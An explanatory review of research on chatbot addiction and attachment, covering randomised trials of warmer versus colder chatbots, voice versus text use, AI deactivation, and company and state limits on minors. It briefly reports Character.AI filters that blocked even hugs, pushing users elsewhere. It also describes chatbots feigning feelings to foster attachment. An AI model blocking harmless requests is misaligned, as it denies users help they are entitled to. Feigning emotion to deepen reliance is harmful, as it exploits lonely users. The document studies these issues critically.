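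Researchers disagree about whether people can become addicted to chatbots. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, dispute the idea of "ChatGPT addiction", arguing that there is too little evidence of people suffering negative consequences or being unable to function. Dongwook Yoon, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, says in the university's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) that AI addiction is a growing problem that some researchers deny. He partly blames companies' deliberate design decisions. His team found posts by people who couldn't stop thinking about a chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or had trouble at work or in their relationships.

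Both sides could be right about different people, because heavy use, attachment and addiction can look alike from outside. A girl who writes fantasy stories with a bot for four hours every evening is a heavy user, but if she stops during exam week without much trouble, nothing is obviously wrong. A widower who says goodnight to his Replika and cries when an update changes its personality is attached to it, but he may still sleep well and see his daughter on Sundays. Addiction would look more like a boy who chats all night, is failing at school, and has deleted and reinstalled the app five times, although he no longer enjoys it much.

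*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) proposes separately measuring how strong the attachment is, how flexibly the person can pause or change their use, and whether their distress or daily functioning gets worse. The widower would score high only on attachment, while the boy would do badly on flexibility and functioning. Nobody has validated the proposal as a test, but it shows how a questionnaire that adds everything into one score could count the widower's grief as a symptom of addiction.

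Many studies mix together heavy use, chatbot design and dependence. According to the review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, some researchers apply DSM-5 criteria for behavioural addictions to AI, others adapt definitions from gaming or social media, and some include features of the relationship with the chatbot. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* warns against treating intensive use or a human-like design as a disorder in itself.

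The experiments' measures of "dependence" mostly cover attachment, such as whether people feel sad when they can't talk to the chatbot or feel that they need it. Few cover whether people try to stop and fail.

### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

The best test of whether design affects attachment is a trial by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of five versions of the same model, Llama-3.1-70B.

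The versions differed in how much "relationship-seeking" behaviour they showed, which covered humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user. An LLM represents its input as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found a direction in those numbers that corresponded to this behaviour. Adding the direction made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model more formal. The researchers scaled the direction by a multiplier from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. This works better than prompting a model to "be friendly", because users can't easily talk the model out of the behaviour.

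The researchers also assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy, with a chatbot that either could or couldn't draw on their earlier conversations. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| What people reported | Difference for warmer versions |
|---|---|
| Finding the chatbot engaging | +7.4 |
| Finding it likeable | +5.4 |
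| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so loneliness or a recent divorce can't explain these differences, whereas either could in the Reddit posts. Warmth did increase attachment. But the increases are modest, and six points of sadness on a 100-point scale is much less serious than skipping school.

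People's enjoyment and attachment also moved in different directions. In the first session, the warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and faster with the warmer versions. The researchers compare this with addiction research that distinguishes "liking" something from "wanting" it, as when a smoker craves a cigarette he hardly enjoys.

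They classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. About one more person in every 23 showed this pattern with a warmer version than with a colder one, which implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%. With warmer versions and emotional topics together, it was one more in every 11.

The researchers call these "signals of dependency formation", which seems too strong. The pattern was nearly as common among people with the colder versions, so most of it can't be due to warmth. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. Someone who had grown slightly bored with the daily chats but was slightly sorry they were ending would fit the pattern.

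Warmth made no clear difference to people's emotional or social health. Emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, differed by 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects on either. People felt a little better immediately after talking to a warmer version, by 2.5 points, but this advantage shrank over the month.

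People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, three times the effect of warmth. Part of this difference comes from the measure, which covers whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI and whether they acted on its advice. People who spent a month discussing subjects such as housing policy had less advice to act on.

Those who discussed emotional topics also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had used the chatbot only once. The emotional group did about as well as these people, and the policy group did slightly better, so people who talked about feelings may have missed a small benefit rather than been harmed. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't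 randomly assign people to the single-session study.

### Time that people chose to spend

An earlier trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab is often taken as evidence that heavy use makes people lonely. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

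These are the main results in the March 2025 version of the paper, apparently in points on each questionnaire's scale. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4 and dependence from 1 to 5. Participants were randomly assigned to the conditions in the first three rows, but they chose how long to use the chatbot each day.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
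| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of a free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The assigned conditions made little difference to dependence. People assigned the engaging voice were slightly less dependent than those assigned text.

Even that result is less certain than it looks, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people talked, and the voice itself affected that. People with the engaging voice spent 6.16 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.35 for those with text. If each extra minute really does add 0.10 points of dependence, the extra 1.81 minutes would add about 0.18 points, more than cancelling the 0.11 in the table. Adjusting for time excludes one of the main ways an appealing voice could make people dependent. Measuring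 the full effect of a voice would require comparing the groups without that adjustment.

The results for time spent support the worry about heavy use. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier and more dependent at the end, and they socialised less with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But a woman whose partner leaves her in the second week may become lonely and talk to ChatGPT more for that reason, and adjusting for her starting score would not account for the effect of the break-up.

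On average, participants' loneliness and socialising both fell slightly during the trial. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible reasons.

Neither trial included use as heavy as the teenagers described. The heaviest user in the OpenAI–MIT trial averaged about 28 minutes a day, and Kirk's participants talked for at most 50 minutes a week. The teenager with 89 hours of screen time in a week spent more than a hundred times the maximum in Kirk's trial. Assigning someone to that much use would be unethical, so researchers need another way to study it.

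### Taking the chatbot away

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. They questioned participants daily during the two weeks and again two weeks after the period ended. The researchers found that people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely and spent more time with others.

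This is better evidence than a correlation with time spent, because the participants who stopped were chosen at random. It also points to a cause that has little to do with emotional bonds. A fifth of the participants had never used AI for social purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers suggest that even practical use may displace human contact. For example, a man who asks ChatGPT how to fix his bicycle might otherwise have called his brother and talked for an hour.

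If that is the reason, making chatbots less warm would not help much, since a cold, efficient chatbot would replace the call just as well. But there are other possible reasons. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and people who expect a break from technology to do them good may report that it has. Someone who has promised to avoid AI for two weeks may also make an effort to fill the time.

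Giving people a chatbot has had less effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. But with about 90 people in each group, the researchers would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and most effects in the bigger trials were smaller than that.

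The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a short daily chat that a researcher requests may displace nothing, while an assistant that someone consults all day may displace a lot. People also form habits around many harmless things, such as the word games, so a habit alone is weak evidence of addiction.

Longer-term studies suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may increase each other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) writes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that lonely people may seek out chatbots for company and become lonelier over time as a result. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, through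 less contact with other people.

A year is long enough to detect slow changes that a four-week trial would miss. But nobody assigned the participants to use chatbots, so an illness or a move to a new city could explain both the use and the loneliness. The deactivation trial found an effect in the same direction, which makes the effect more believable, although that trial mostly concerned a different kind of use.

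### Should chatbots be less warm?

According to Drexel University, the researchers who studied the 5,126 posts warn against chatbots that merely seem warm, and want developers to optimise mental health programs for supportive conversations with clear boundaries rather than for emotional bonding. They based this partly on the "bond paradox", for which their own counts gave little direct evidence. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the advice about warmth better than the posts do, because it shows that warmth increases attachment without improving well-being or making a chatbot more helpful.

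The trial doesn't show that warmth harms people. Because it tested many features at once, it also can't show whether removing a chatbot's claims to have had a childhood would reduce attachment more than removing its jokes. "Warm" also covers very different replies. A chatbot that says "That sounds like a horrible day" is being kind without pretending anything, while one that says "I missed you all night" is claiming a feeling that the user may then feel responsible for.

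Attachment and appeal both peaked at a warmth multiplier of about 0.5 and fell at 1, perhaps because people found the warmest version excessive. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on the same scale, and models had been getting warmer since 2023. If that trend has continued, ordinary chatbots may be approaching the level at which people become most attached.

Here is what researchers have tested so far, and what each change cost:

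| Change | Effect | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chatbot less relationship-seeking (Kirk and colleagues) | Less sadness at parting, reliance and wish for AI companionship | Less engaging and likeable, especially at first; slightly lower mood after conversations; no loss of helpfulness |
| Removing its memory of earlier conversations (Kirk and colleagues) | Mostly none, though it seemed slightly less like a friend | Little measurable cost |
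| Using text instead of an engaging voice (Fang and colleagues) | Less time spent, but slightly more dependence for the same time | Slightly more loneliness for the same time |
| Giving up AI for two weeks (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) | Less loneliness and more time with people | All the help that AI had provided |

Most people seem to lose little with a less relationship-seeking chatbot. Participants came to like the colder versions more over the month, so some of the early loss of appeal was temporary. This is a problem for developers, who usually train models on people's preferences in single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason chatbots have become so sociable.

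Making a chatbot too cold can also do harm. When the trial ended, participants could say goodbye to their chatbot, and 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. The averages may also hide people who benefit from warmth. Kirk's 2,028 participants represented the general population, whereas in the trial of Kai, lonelier students improved more than the rest. Someone who has nobody else to talk to could lose more from a colder chatbot than Kirk's average participant did.

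The advice about boundaries is harder to judge because the word can mean many things, and researchers have tested few of them. One boundary is reminding users that they are talking to software. This may well prevent some misunderstandings, but the teenagers grieved for characters they already knew were artificial. Another is limiting repeated requests for reassurance, which none of these trials tested.

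For their study of teenagers, Namvarpour and colleagues developed design principles called CARE. Under CARE, developers should expect people to bring emotional needs to a product sold as entertainment, and should not assume that users have supportive families or friends to go back to. The chatbot should be supportive without pretending to be human. It should also make leaving easy, for example by bringing a story to a natural stopping point and saving it. The researchers also suggest usage tracking and personal limits.

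These ideas are sensible but untested. The researchers support the one about easy exits with studies of video games, in which players were less frustrated when they could save their progress before leaving. A saved story might make it easier for a boy to go to bed, or it might give him a reason to come back early the next morning. Only a trial could show which, and it would have to measure users' sleep and attempts to cut down, as well as how attached they feel.

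The teenagers' posts also give some idea of the drawbacks of badly designed limits. In 17 of them, people had left Character.AI because they found its filters too strict, and one complained that it had started to block even hugs. Blocking a hug does not relieve the loneliness that led someone to ask for one, and some of these users had moved to similar sites, so their lower use of Character.AI does not show that the filters helped them.

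### Limits by companies and lawmakers

Character.AI has gone further than any of these proposals. It had allowed users as young as 13, but in November 2025 it began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s. Many teenagers reported confusion or distress when their access ended, and experts warned that sudden removal could harm those who relied on the bots every day. Namvarpour and colleagues cite this as a reason to let people leave gradually and on their own terms.

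American states have also been passing laws on chatbots. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science (JCOTS), reviews other states' legislation from the past year, proposals in Congress, and lawsuits. It discusses emotional harm, AI companionship and use by minors, and covers two chatbot bills that Virginia lawmakers introduced in their last session.

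Rules for minors have the least experimental evidence behind them. Kirk's participants were all adults, and those in the OpenAI–MIT trial were about 40 on average, so neither trial can show whether a 15-year-old would become more attached to a warm chatbot than these participants did. A company that has to restrict teenagers' access could help fill this gap by choosing at random which accounts lose access in the first month and which in the second. Researchers could then compare the two groups' sleep, loneliness and contact with friends before the second group loses access.
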